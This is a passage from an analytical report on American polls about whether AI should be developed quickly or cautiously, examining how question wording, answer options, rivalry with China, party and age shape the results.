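That reasoning is harder for people who think China is already ahead. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% said China, 12% said the United States and 33% weren't sure. Dahlkamp reports that the research company Public First had recently found just over half of Americans calling the United States the dominant AI power. The wording may explain much of the difference, since Pew's respondents could say they weren't sure, and being more advanced at developing AI isn't quite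 the same as being the dominant power. A country that is behind has to move faster than its rival to catch up, so someone who believes the United States is behind and wants it both to slow down and to overtake China needs China to slow down even more.

This would probably take an agreement, and Fox's May 2026 poll found voters evenly divided about coordinating with other countries. But people who care about beating China don't necessarily reject cooperation. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom respondents would trust most to manage advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above", followed by partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business. People who put more weight on American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above".

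A less generous explanation is that many people haven't compared the two views. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey from before ChatGPT, asked Americans whether they agreed with two statements. One supported more investment in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened an arms race. The other supported cooperation with China, even if the United States gave up some of its advantages. If people had seen these as rival policies, those who agreed with one would usually have rejected the other. Instead, the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

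The CBS answers could have the same explanation. Most people may like the idea of both winning and being careful, without having decided what to do if they can't have both.

### Polls that make people choose

Three organisations have asked Americans to make that choice. AIPI asked two questions in June 2024, which TIME reported, and Fox News asked one in December 2025. Change Research, a polling company, asked about rules and innovation in March 2025 (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 2025) and about rules and China in April 2026. The table summarises the options as each published account describes them.

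| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result | Stated cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI in TIME, June 2024, 1,040 people | A careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care | None |
| AIPI in TIME, same survey | Using the US advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, with safety restrictions and testing | Building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% | None |
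| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness | 62% to 20% | Slower innovation |
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach that manages potential risks to the United States | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 | None, though the other option hints at one |
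| Change Research in Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules for AI | Protecting the US lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules | Possibly ceding the lead to China |

AIPI's first question is the least fair to supporters of speed. The cautious option kept dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, so a voter who worried about China had a good reason to choose it. The question also included no warning that the United States might fall behind. The 75% figure shows that voters in both parties preferred security measures to a race, but it is weak evidence of what they would give up to be careful.

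The second AIPI question named China, and support for the cautious option was only 50%. However, 27% chose neither option, and about 68% of those who did choose took the cautious side. The cautious option was also unusual because it assumed that the United States already had an advantage and could use it to stop every other country from building a powerful system. This let voters who accepted the assumption choose caution without giving up on beating China, but it might have put off those who doubted it.

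Fox's question was more balanced because it gave a purpose for each option and didn't mention drawbacks. "To stay ahead" suggests that a careful country might lose its lead, but the question didn't say so directly. Few voters avoided the choice. The full results in Fox News (2025) show "don't know" in brackets, which usually means that interviewers accept the answer but don't offer it. On most questions in that survey, 1% or fewer gave that answer.

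In March 2025, Change Research asked a question that gave each option a downside: strict rules "even if it slows innovation", or fewer rules with an increase in AI risk. This is fairer than the AIPI and Fox questions, but slower innovation is a milder loss than defeat by China. Swartz also mentions that a majority in the same survey preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. Preserving the American lead over China was a worthwhile goal to 65% of respondents, so at least 27% must have wanted both the lead and strict rules that might slow innovation.

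The April 2026 question is the strongest test of the argument about China. Change Research told voters that stricter rules could mean giving up the lead, and most still chose the rules. Supporters of speed could fairly object that "the lead" sounds like a matter of national pride. They care about the lead because they fear a stronger Chinese military and lost American jobs, and the question apparently didn't mention either.

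Supporters of caution can also object to the question, because it linked safety rules to losing the lead, and it is far from certain that rules would have that effect. If the link made voters more reluctant to support rules, a neutral question would have found a larger majority. Some voters may have chosen rules because they didn't believe the link, so their answers wouldn't show that they accept losing the lead. Others do seem willing to accept it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press after its September 2026 poll that she didn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

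For these reasons, Change Research's majority is better evidence of a preference for caution than the larger percentages from Fox and AIPI. But it shows support for stricter rules, and a voter could want those while hoping they wouldn't slow development much.

In a survey for the think tank Searchlight, respondents also favoured regulated development, by 67% to 15%, on a question about China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a survey in which more people supported AI guardrails than believed America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and creative organisations that want limits on AI, paid for that survey.

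### Whether mentioning China changes the answer

In all of these polls, more respondents chose caution than speed, so rivalry with China doesn't reverse the preference, at least as pollsters have worded the choice so far. It might still weaken it. Testing that would require a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of one sample get the same question with or without a mention of China. Any difference beyond sampling error could then be attributed to the mention. No pollster appears to have published such an experiment on safety and speed.

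The nearest substitute is a comparison between two Fox News polls. The December 2025 question named China, while the May 2026 question asked whether AI regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, without naming China in the options. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a split for May almost identical to December's, but so much else in the wording changed that the comparison proves little. The cautious option was easier to accept in May, but "promoting innovation" may also appeal to more voters than a race with China, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

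Change Research's two polls point weakly in the other direction. In March 2025, when the stated downside of strict rules was slower innovation, a majority of Republicans supported them. In April 2026, when the downside was losing the lead to China, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Mentioning China may have reduced support for caution, but the difference could also reflect a year of political argument about AI.

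GovAI ran a randomised experiment on rivalry with China. All respondents read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group then answered the two questions about military investment and cooperation, while three other groups each read a short news article before answering. One article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of an arms race leading to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

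The article about staying ahead of China barely changed people's answers. The one quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, while the one quoting Hawking had little effect. This suggests that the argument for racing may not persuade many people who don't already accept it. But every group had read about China before seeing an article, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of mentioning China. The experiment was also about weapons, and people may feel differently about a race between companies.

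*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* found that randomly chosen Chinese internet users became more willing to share personal data with private companies when reminded of the US-China competition over AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. A reminder of a foreign rival can therefore change what people will accept from their own country's technology industry, at least in China and on privacy.

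A similar test for Americans would be cheap to run. Fox has sometimes asked only half its sample a question, so it could ask 500 voters its December question and another 500 the same question without the words about China. If about 80% chose care in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points before weighting, which is small enough to detect a substantial effect. If a third group read that a careful United States would fall behind China, Fox could also separate the effect of naming a rival from the effect of stating a loss.

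## The case that the answers depend on the question

Without split-ballot experiments, nobody can say exactly how much of the cautious majority reflects public opinion and how much reflects question wording. A sceptic can reasonably argue that wording matters a great deal. Many people have never thought about how fast AI should develop, so they work out an answer on the spot, and few reject options described as "careful" or "right". When a poll mentions a downside only briefly, as in "even if it slows innovation", respondents can accept it without giving anything up.

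Pollsters agree that wording matters. According to the methods note to the May 2026 Fox News poll, "question wording and order can influence results", in addition to sampling error. People disagree about how strong the influence is, and whether it could make a public that prefers speed appear to prefer care.

### People without a settled view

Political scientists use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who had no opinion before the interview. Polls can't count these answers directly, but the share of people who choose "not sure" gives some idea of how common they are. Pew found that 16% were not sure about the pace of AI. The share is higher when the options are less familiar. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports the results of the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey of 1,228 people, in which 34% were not sure whether they preferred a temporary ban on larger AI systems or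 no regulation, and 39% were not sure about a proposed foundation to support the government's technology standards agency.

When the institute repeated the choice between a ban and no regulation in June 2026, only about 20% were unsure. Some people may have formed an opinion in the meantime, but the second sample also consisted of likely voters, who tend to have more opinions about public questions than other people do. The fall in unsure answers also exaggerates the change in opinion. Support for the ban rose from 48% to 63%, but only from 73% to 79% among people who picked one of the two options. Both questions described a temporary ban in almost the same words, so a milder ban doesn't explain the rise.

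An experiment suggests that many views on AI can shift quickly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 US residents surveyed before and after reading a packet of articles. Of these, 97 read warnings about severe dangers from AI. The rest read neutral explanations of AI systems, written either in language that made the systems sound human or in plainer language. The warnings changed people's views substantially, while the human-sounding language had little or no effect.

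That result gives the sceptic some support, because an opinion that changes after a few pages of reading was probably not firm. But the participants were responding to new arguments, which is a sensible reason to change one's mind. The experiment also included no question about the speed of development, and no packet argued for faster progress, so it can't show whether people would be persuaded as easily to favour it.

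A forced-choice question hides undecided people by making them pick a side, which can greatly change the ratio between the two sides. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, care beat speed by 77% to 23%, or about 3 to 1. In Gallup's poll that spring, the result was 80% to 9%, or about 9 to 1. The shares choosing care were only three points apart, but Gallup let people say they were unsure, and 11% did.

Ratios are this unstable because the smaller side is the divisor. Adding ten points to Gallup's 80 would raise the ratio from about 9:1 to 10:1, while adding ten points to its 9 would cut it to about 4:1. The pace polls show the same effect. Pew found 63 to 2 for "too fast" against "too slow", or about 30:1, while AP-NORC found 64 to 8, or 8:1. The share who choose caution is therefore a better guide than the ratio.

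Those two polls also give no sign that undecided people make up much of the cautious majority. If they picked whichever answer sounded cautious, AP-NORC should have recorded a clearly larger share for "too fast" than Pew did.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. This tendency, called acquiescence, is a particular problem for agree-disagree questions.

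An Ipsos poll from March 2026 seems to be an example. *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a roundup by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation, reports that 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with its advancement. At least 42% therefore agreed with both. A sceptic might say these people were simply agreeing with each statement put to them, even though the two conflict.

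But someone can consistently agree with both statements, because one is about the development of the technology and the other is about how people should respond to it. A bookkeeper who has to learn a new AI tool every few months could agree with both, and could want slower development because she has to keep up. The same goes for another Ipsos poll that Bevan reports, in which 63% said AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more.

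Some acquiescence is still likely. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people in the March poll would agree with any statement. Of the other 85, 51 (60%) would then have agreed on the merits that AI should slow down. For opinion to be evenly divided, with 34 of the remaining 68 agreeing on the merits, 32 of every 100 respondents would have to agree with anything, which would be a lot of acquiescence. Ipsos could measure it by showing half the sample the reverse statement, that AI development needs to speed up, and seeing how many agreed.

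Two polls from the winter of 2022–23 show how much support can differ between a broad statement and a concrete proposal. In MITRE's Harris poll, 82% supported government regulation of AI. When Monmouth University then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, 55% were in favour and 41% were opposed. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, might account for some of the 27-point gap. Some probably also comes from people who like the idea of regulation but distrust federal agencies.

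The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the questions from its June 2026 survey, includes three agree-disagree items with no opposing argument. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each. One item combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The 84% who agreed with it may have been agreeing mainly with one of the claims. In the same survey, proposals presented with arguments from supporters and critics received less support, from 55% for shared international standards to 71% for mandatory safety tests. These proposals also differed in content from the agree-disagree items, so the missing arguments may explain only part of the gap.

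The January 2025 survey allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people answered two questions in a row about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies. The first question said only that the standards were meant to protect the technology from theft by foreign adversaries, and 68% were in favour with 9% opposed. The second added that critics saw the standards as burdensome and a threat to innovation. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%, which cut the lead from 59 points to 49. Some people may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so two separate samples might have shown a larger effect.

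### Words that favour one side

In 1941 the researcher Donald Rugg reported a classic split-ballot experiment, in which two similar groups of Americans answered differently worded questions about public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62% said it should not. When the question was whether it should *forbid* them, only 46% said it should. Refusing to allow a speech has the same effect as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher, so fewer people agreed to it. The experiment shows that many people had no fixed position on the matter, so neither percentage is the true one.

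Polls on AI include similar pairs of questions, though without Rugg's experimental control. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked whether people cared more about keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies or about giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. The first option won 52% to 27%. In June 2026, the institute added "and maintaining America's strategic advantage" to that option, and it won 71% to 17%. The added phrase gave people another reason to choose the option that was already ahead, though opinion may have changed between the surveys, and the second sample was different.

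An option can also gain support from detailed wording. Another question in the June 2026 survey asked whether the federal government should focus on helping companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models before release. The review option mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. The quick development option named no specific benefit, although the introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors. Review won by 69% to 19%. A supporter of speed could fairly ask how review would have done against an option that mentioned new medicines.

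The order of the questions probably helped too, because voters in that survey were already thinking about the risks when they chose between regulation, a ban and no regulation. By that point they had read that AI posed a serious risk of escaping human control and had answered a question about an "off switch".

But strong language doesn't always help the side that uses it. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports reactions to messages from a progressive polling project. A message about building data centres in a way that protects consumers and the environment had a net score of +44. An angrier one about trying to "slow or stop the rampant construction" scored only +4, although it also mentioned health, consumer costs and billionaires getting richer. The two messages recommend different policies, so tone isn't the only difference between them. People seem to have liked putting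 conditions on construction much more than slowing or stopping it.

### What the alternative is

The alternative offered can matter more than the wording. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between a ban and no regulation, and 48% chose the ban while 18% chose no regulation. Searchlight's survey also offered a choice between a ban and no regulation, but 30% chose the ban, 34% chose no regulation and 36% were unsure. The share of undecided respondents was similar in both surveys. Among those who gave an answer, 73% chose the ban in the institute's poll, compared with 47% in Searchlight's.

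The institute made its ban fairly easy to accept. It would apply only to systems larger than those that already existed, it would last "for the time being", and companies could build the larger systems once research had proved them safe. Many people who chose this ban might reject one that had no end date or that covered AI they already use. The opposing position would also sound better if a pollster described a lack of regulation as freedom to innovate.

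Transformer, which commissioned the poll, wrote that the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it proceed without safety guardrails. This overstated the result, because the ban in the poll still allowed work on systems of existing size, and fewer than half of respondents chose it.

| Restriction | Alternative | Chose restriction | Chose alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
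| Temporary ban on larger AI systems (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | No regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| The same temporary ban (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | Safety mandates | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Ban (Searchlight) | No regulation | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Ban on local data centres (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| The same data centre ban (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

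The last two rows come from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey and are the clearest evidence in the table. The same voters considered an identically worded data centre ban both times, and support dropped by 19 points when the alternative included rules. A newspaper could have accurately reported that most voters wanted to ban local data centres, or that most didn't, but either report would have misled readers who didn't know which alternative voters had been given.

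Searchlight's result therefore doesn't contradict its finding that 67% preferred regulated development. Neither a ban nor no regulation matched the views of people who want AI to develop under rules. Some chose the ban, some chose no regulation, and more than a third said they weren't sure, which may have been the best answer available to them.

A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 shows that the same people can agree by a very large majority on one question and divide on another. In it, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The poll then offered four views of what AI companies should do about pace: 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Another 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed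 up, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Even if everyone who wanted a stop also supported the standards, at least 56% of the sample must have supported the standards without wanting a stop. At least 9% supported them without choosing either a stop or a slowdown. This last group accepted that standards *might* slow AI development but didn't choose a slowdown when offered one directly. The 86% support for the standards is good evidence that people will accept some delay for safety, but much weaker evidence that they want delay.

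Quinnipiac's four answer options may also have made the public look more cautious than a question about pace would. Two of the options were cautious and only one favored going faster, so someone with a mild preference for care had two answers to choose from. Together the cautious options drew 77%, compared with the 64% who told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was developing too fast. The current pace was acceptable to 14% in Quinnipiac's poll and 27% in AP-NORC's. The answer options are a plausible reason for the gap but not the only possible one, because Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, whereas AP-NORC asked people to judge the present speed.

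Support for stopping AI development depends especially on which other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. In Quinnipiac's poll, less than half that share chose to stop. Most supporters of a pause may see it as an acceptable way to get safer AI, but prefer a slowdown if a pollster offers one.

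### Whether people feel the cost

Mentioning a downside can change many people's answers when it is easy to imagine. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question included the possibility of thousands of US military casualties, support was 43%. "Slower innovation" is much harder to picture than thousands of dead and wounded soldiers, so the sceptic can argue that AI pollsters mention downsides without making anyone think about them.

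Fathom designed its early 2026 survey to measure support after people had considered the drawbacks. Forbes Tate Partners interviewed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February. According to Axios, respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw some of the drawbacks, such as liability risks for companies or higher costs for taxpayers, and finally chose between competing positions. Support for international cooperation fell by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%, when cooperation would require the United States to cede control.

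This is the only before-and-after result that Axios reports, and it concerns cooperation between countries rather than speed. Fathom says that the public's highest priorities, including child safety and corporate accountability, "hold up" even when the trade-offs are explicit. Support for those priorities may have been easier to maintain because most respondents expect someone else to pay for a company's liability, while many Americans would feel a loss of national control as their own.

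International cooperation also looks like a weak point in other polls. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute told voters that agreements could constrain American developers while China carried on without restrictions, and 55% still supported shared safety standards, while 26% opposed them. Fox's earlier question on coordination split voters almost evenly. So support for cooperation depends heavily on what people think it involves. A company or politician who wanted all the main companies to slow down together couldn't assume the public would support the international part.

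The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, briefing them on AI's benefits and dangers before asking for their views. The questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) describes positive results from AI as well as worries, including attacks on energy grids and experts' concerns about highly capable systems. The University of Maryland reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still supported five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, concluded that the public was wary of regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

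This answers part of the sceptic's case, because people can take an objection to regulation seriously and still support regulation. But the briefing also described dangers that many respondents might not have had in mind, so it could have raised support as well as tested it. The respondents were also considering rules, which don't necessarily slow development much. A comparable survey on speed would tell people how long a delay might last and which products would arrive late, then ask whether they still wanted the delay.

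### Looking for a poll in which speed wins

Defenders of the polls reply that wording changes the size of the cautious majority but seldom its direction. The AI Policy Institute tested this with eight questions about federal oversight in its June 2026 survey, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lowest figure was for letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks, which was described as work the government was already doing with companies. Mandatory testing before release sounds stricter but got 71%. Differences of this size evidently don't reflect how strict a policy is, so politicians shouldn't use them to rank proposals. A majority favoured oversight on all eight questions, though one organisation that favours oversight wrote them all.

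Several organisations polled the public about pausing AI development, so their results can be compared. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. That spring, YouGov asked about the proposal in several wordings and found between 58% and 61% in favour and between 19% and 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral. Among people who took a side, about three-quarters supported the pause in YouGov's polls and about two-thirds in Rethink's. Support also outweighed opposition in every subgroup that Rethink examined. In July, just under half supported a legally enforced pause in a poll by the AI Policy Institute. Wording determined whether a pause had majority support, but in each poll supporters outnumbered opponents by about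 two to one or more.

Direct choices between care and speed are even more one-sided. In the Axios Harris poll, 23% chose speed, as did about 20% when Fox mentioned China. Only 5% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible", according to Public Citizen. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute presented quick development, through subsidies and limited regulation, as a way for the United States to keep its lead over China. Even then, 25% chose it, while 45% preferred restricting China's progress with export controls and security requirements, and 30% were unsure.

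Searchlight's result, in which no regulation led a ban by 34% to 30%, comes closest to showing a public preference against caution. The lead is 4 points, and in a sample of 1,000 the margin of error on it would be about 5. Most cautious people also reject a ban when they can choose rules instead. Someone who chose no regulation may have thought a ban too extreme without wanting AI to develop any faster.

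Public First's March 2023 poll is a stronger exception. Half the sample preferred the current pace or a faster one, and only a third wanted a slowdown. But acceleration wasn't the most popular answer, and fewer people chose the current pace in the 2026 polls that offered it.

Fathom's survey had the most favourable result for AI in general, with 40% of people excited about it, 23% concerned and 35% both. The AI Policy Institute found nearly the reverse in June 2026, with 18% excited and 56% concerned. The institute offered a neutral answer but not "both", so people with strong hopes and strong fears had no answer that fit. Fathom's "both" option may explain why so few of its respondents said they were only concerned, but it can't explain why twice as many were excited. Different samples or earlier questions could be responsible. The public can therefore seem mostly excited in one survey and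 mostly concerned in another, though many of Fathom's excited respondents also wanted stronger oversight.

The search is limited because pollsters have rarely asked the question a supporter of speed would write, such as whether people would accept somewhat less testing of AI models to get a cancer treatment two years earlier. That question could well produce a closer result than questions mentioning "breakthroughs" or "innovation" have. But AI companies and their trade groups can afford to commission such a poll and have a strong interest in publishing a majority for speed. None appears to have published one, which is modest evidence that it is hard to find a wording that produces such a majority.

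## How the preference differs among groups of Americans

Breakdowns by party, age and sex show no large group that prefers speed. The groups differ mainly in the size of their cautious majorities. Republicans in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll came closest to preferring speed, but 54% of them still said AI was developing too fast. Pollsters agree on how women and men differ, and mostly agree on how Democrats and Republicans differ, but their findings on age conflict.

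### Democrats and Republicans

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a careful approach. In 2026, three YouGov polls and one AP-NORC poll all found Democrats more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast.

| Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
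| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov (2026), 25–27 July | 68% | 65% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | – | 54% | 22 points |

YouGov's polls suggest, but only weakly, that the parties moved apart quickly over the summer. In a May poll by AP-NORC (2026), the margin of error was ±5.8 points for the 486 Democrats and ±5.9 for the 412 Republicans, so the margin on the gap between them was about 8 points. YouGov's party groups are probably of similar size, so its gaps of 9, 5 and 12 points could all come from a steady gap of about 9.

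The dip in June also depends on how many people gave no view, since more Democrats than Republicans chose none of the three answers in that poll. Among those who said "too quickly" or "about right", 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose "too quickly". The split was almost the same in May, when YouGov apparently offered no "not sure" option.

The 22-point party gap in AP-NORC's poll is harder to attribute to chance. It is 13 points wider than YouGov's average, and with 2,140 respondents, its margin of error is about 6 points. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who had by then spoken out against slowing AI down, according to the Los Angeles Times. The difference could also come from the samples, because AP-NORC recruits respondents at random while YouGov uses volunteers.

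A gap of that size did exist before September on a question about government regulation. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, the figures were 80% and 58%. By contrast, when Fox News asked in May what regulation should put first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said the public interest, an answer few voters in either party would reject.

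Fox found a much sharper division over working with other countries. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with others, and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international agreement to slow AI down could therefore lose the support of Republicans who want AI developed carefully at home.

### Whether the change of government explains the gap

People tend to trust government more when their own party runs it, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll and the 2026 polls. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows how much trust has changed. The table gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with little or no confidence in government.

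| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, August 2024 | Democrats, February 2026 | Republicans, August 2024 | Republicans, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

The parties swapped places in their views of government, as would be expected after a change of president. The partisan gap that Annenberg found probably has the same cause, at least in part, because a Democrat who says the government has done too little is also criticising Trump. Similarly, CBS News (2026) found in May that Democrats and independents doubted the government's AI policy, while Republicans were divided.

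Democrats' confidence in companies fell even though control of the companies didn't change. Democrats may associate the companies with an administration they dislike, or may have become less enthusiastic about AI itself. In December 2025, Fox News found that the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI had risen 7 points in two years, and 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals.

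The AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026 is a more direct test, because some of its questions described proposals as the administration's own work. One described testing of advanced models before release that the federal government was already doing with companies, and 65% of Republicans supported it, compared with 56% of Democrats. Another described a formal safety review that White House officials were considering, which 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported. But when asked to choose between reviewing models for safety and helping companies develop AI quickly, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose review.

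Each party group had only about 350 people, so none of these gaps is precise. But the same people answered all three questions, and the party difference shifted by 21 points from the testing question to the choice between review and quick development. Republicans seem willing to support safety checks by a government they trust. The parties were at most 5 points apart on that survey's agree-disagree items, which mentioned no current policy.

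The mention of terrorists and foreign adversaries in the careful option may also help explain why the institute found the parties level in 2024. It could have drawn in Republicans who cared more about security than about speed. In the 2026 survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI aimed at China, Russia and other adversaries. However, Democrats were slightly ahead (77% to 74%) on a question about keeping AI from America's enemies, so mentioning enemies doesn't always win over more Republicans than Democrats.

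The change of government probably explains much of the partisan gap on regulation. The evidence that it also explains the gap on the pace of AI is more circumstantial, because Pew asked about confidence in government, and someone with no confidence in government could want AI to go faster or slower. The gap may also change again. AP-NORC found that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither party was.

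### Age

Polls conflict on whether younger or older Americans are more cautious. Axios reports that in its May 2025 poll with Harris, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to build AI slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. Seven months later, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely to favour caution than those aged 65 and over. In YouGov's poll of 9–11 May 2026, people aged 65 and over were again the most likely to say AI was moving too fast, at 79%, but AP-NORC found the reverse in September.

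Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found almost no difference by age in February, when 61% to 65% of each age group said "too quickly".

| Poll | How the pollster found people | Cautious answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris, May 2025 | Volunteers, very probably | Build AI slowly | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (boomers) |
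| Fox News, December 2025 | Random selection from a voter file | Careful approach | Higher | Lower |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Random selection | Too quickly | 61–65% | 61–65% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Volunteers | Too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Random selection | Too little regulation | 74% (under 30) | 70% (65 and over) |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Random selection | Too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |

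The type of question can't explain the conflict, because Harris and Fox got opposite results from trade-off questions, and YouGov and AP-NORC got opposite results from pace questions. The details of a question might matter more. Fox's option for speed mentioned staying ahead of China, which could have attracted older voters, while Harris's offered earlier breakthroughs. But the pace questions from YouGov and AP-NORC were very similar and had no such difference.

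Changes in opinion could explain the differences between these polls only if opinion had changed direction repeatedly. Older people were the more cautious group in May 2025, younger people in December, neither in February, older people in May and younger people in September. Between the last two polls, the share of the oldest group saying "too fast" would have had to fall from 79% to 60% in about four months. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026 and found much smaller changes. The share who wanted more regulation rose from 70% to 74% among under-30s and fell from 73% to 70% among people 65 and over.

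Polls often include few people from each age group. For a random sample of 200 people, the margin of error is ±6.9 points at 95% confidence, and weighting makes it larger. AP-NORC's May poll had a margin of ±8.7 points for its 219 independents, which implies about ±9 for a group of 200. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is about ±13 points.

A 10-point gap between two groups of 200 people could be due to chance alone. AP-NORC's gap between young and old is 10 points, although its age groups were probably larger than 200. YouGov's gap is 15 points and Harris's gap between boomers and millennials is 28, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Chance also can't explain why YouGov and AP-NORC disagree. Their gaps run in opposite directions and differ by 25 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 18 points even if every group had only 200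 people.

How the pollsters recruited people fits the results better. Older people were more cautious in both polls that used volunteers. In the four that selected people at random, either the youngest group was more cautious than the oldest or the gap was too small to tell which was more cautious. The same division appears in general views of AI. Pew found that 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over, and Annenberg found 47% and 30% on a similar question about the country. In YouGov's May poll, by contrast, 33% of under-30s were optimistic, the highest share of any age group, though pessimists outnumbered optimists among them too.

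Young volunteers may like technology more than others their age, and some may click through quickly to collect the reward, which would pull their group's results towards an even split. But careless answers can't be the whole reason. If millennials really agreed with boomers, about two-thirds of them would have had to answer the Harris poll at random to bring 91% down to 63%. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since there are only six polls. A pollster could check by asking both kinds of sample the same question in the same week.

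Pew's result deserves the most weight for now because it comes from a random sample that included 723 people under 30. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of error of ±4.3 points for that group, so a large age difference in either direction would probably have shown up. Quinnipiac University also found little difference in general concern about AI in March 2026, when 81% of millennials, 79% of Generation X and 82% of boomers were very or somewhat concerned.

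People in early middle age may be a little less cautious than younger or older people. Millennials had the lowest figure in the Harris poll. In Annenberg's first survey of 2026, 57% of people aged 30 to 49 thought the government had done too little about AI, compared with 70% of those under 30 and 73% of those 65 and over. The differences were smaller in Annenberg's second survey, and Pew's results on pace hardly differed by age.

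### Women and men

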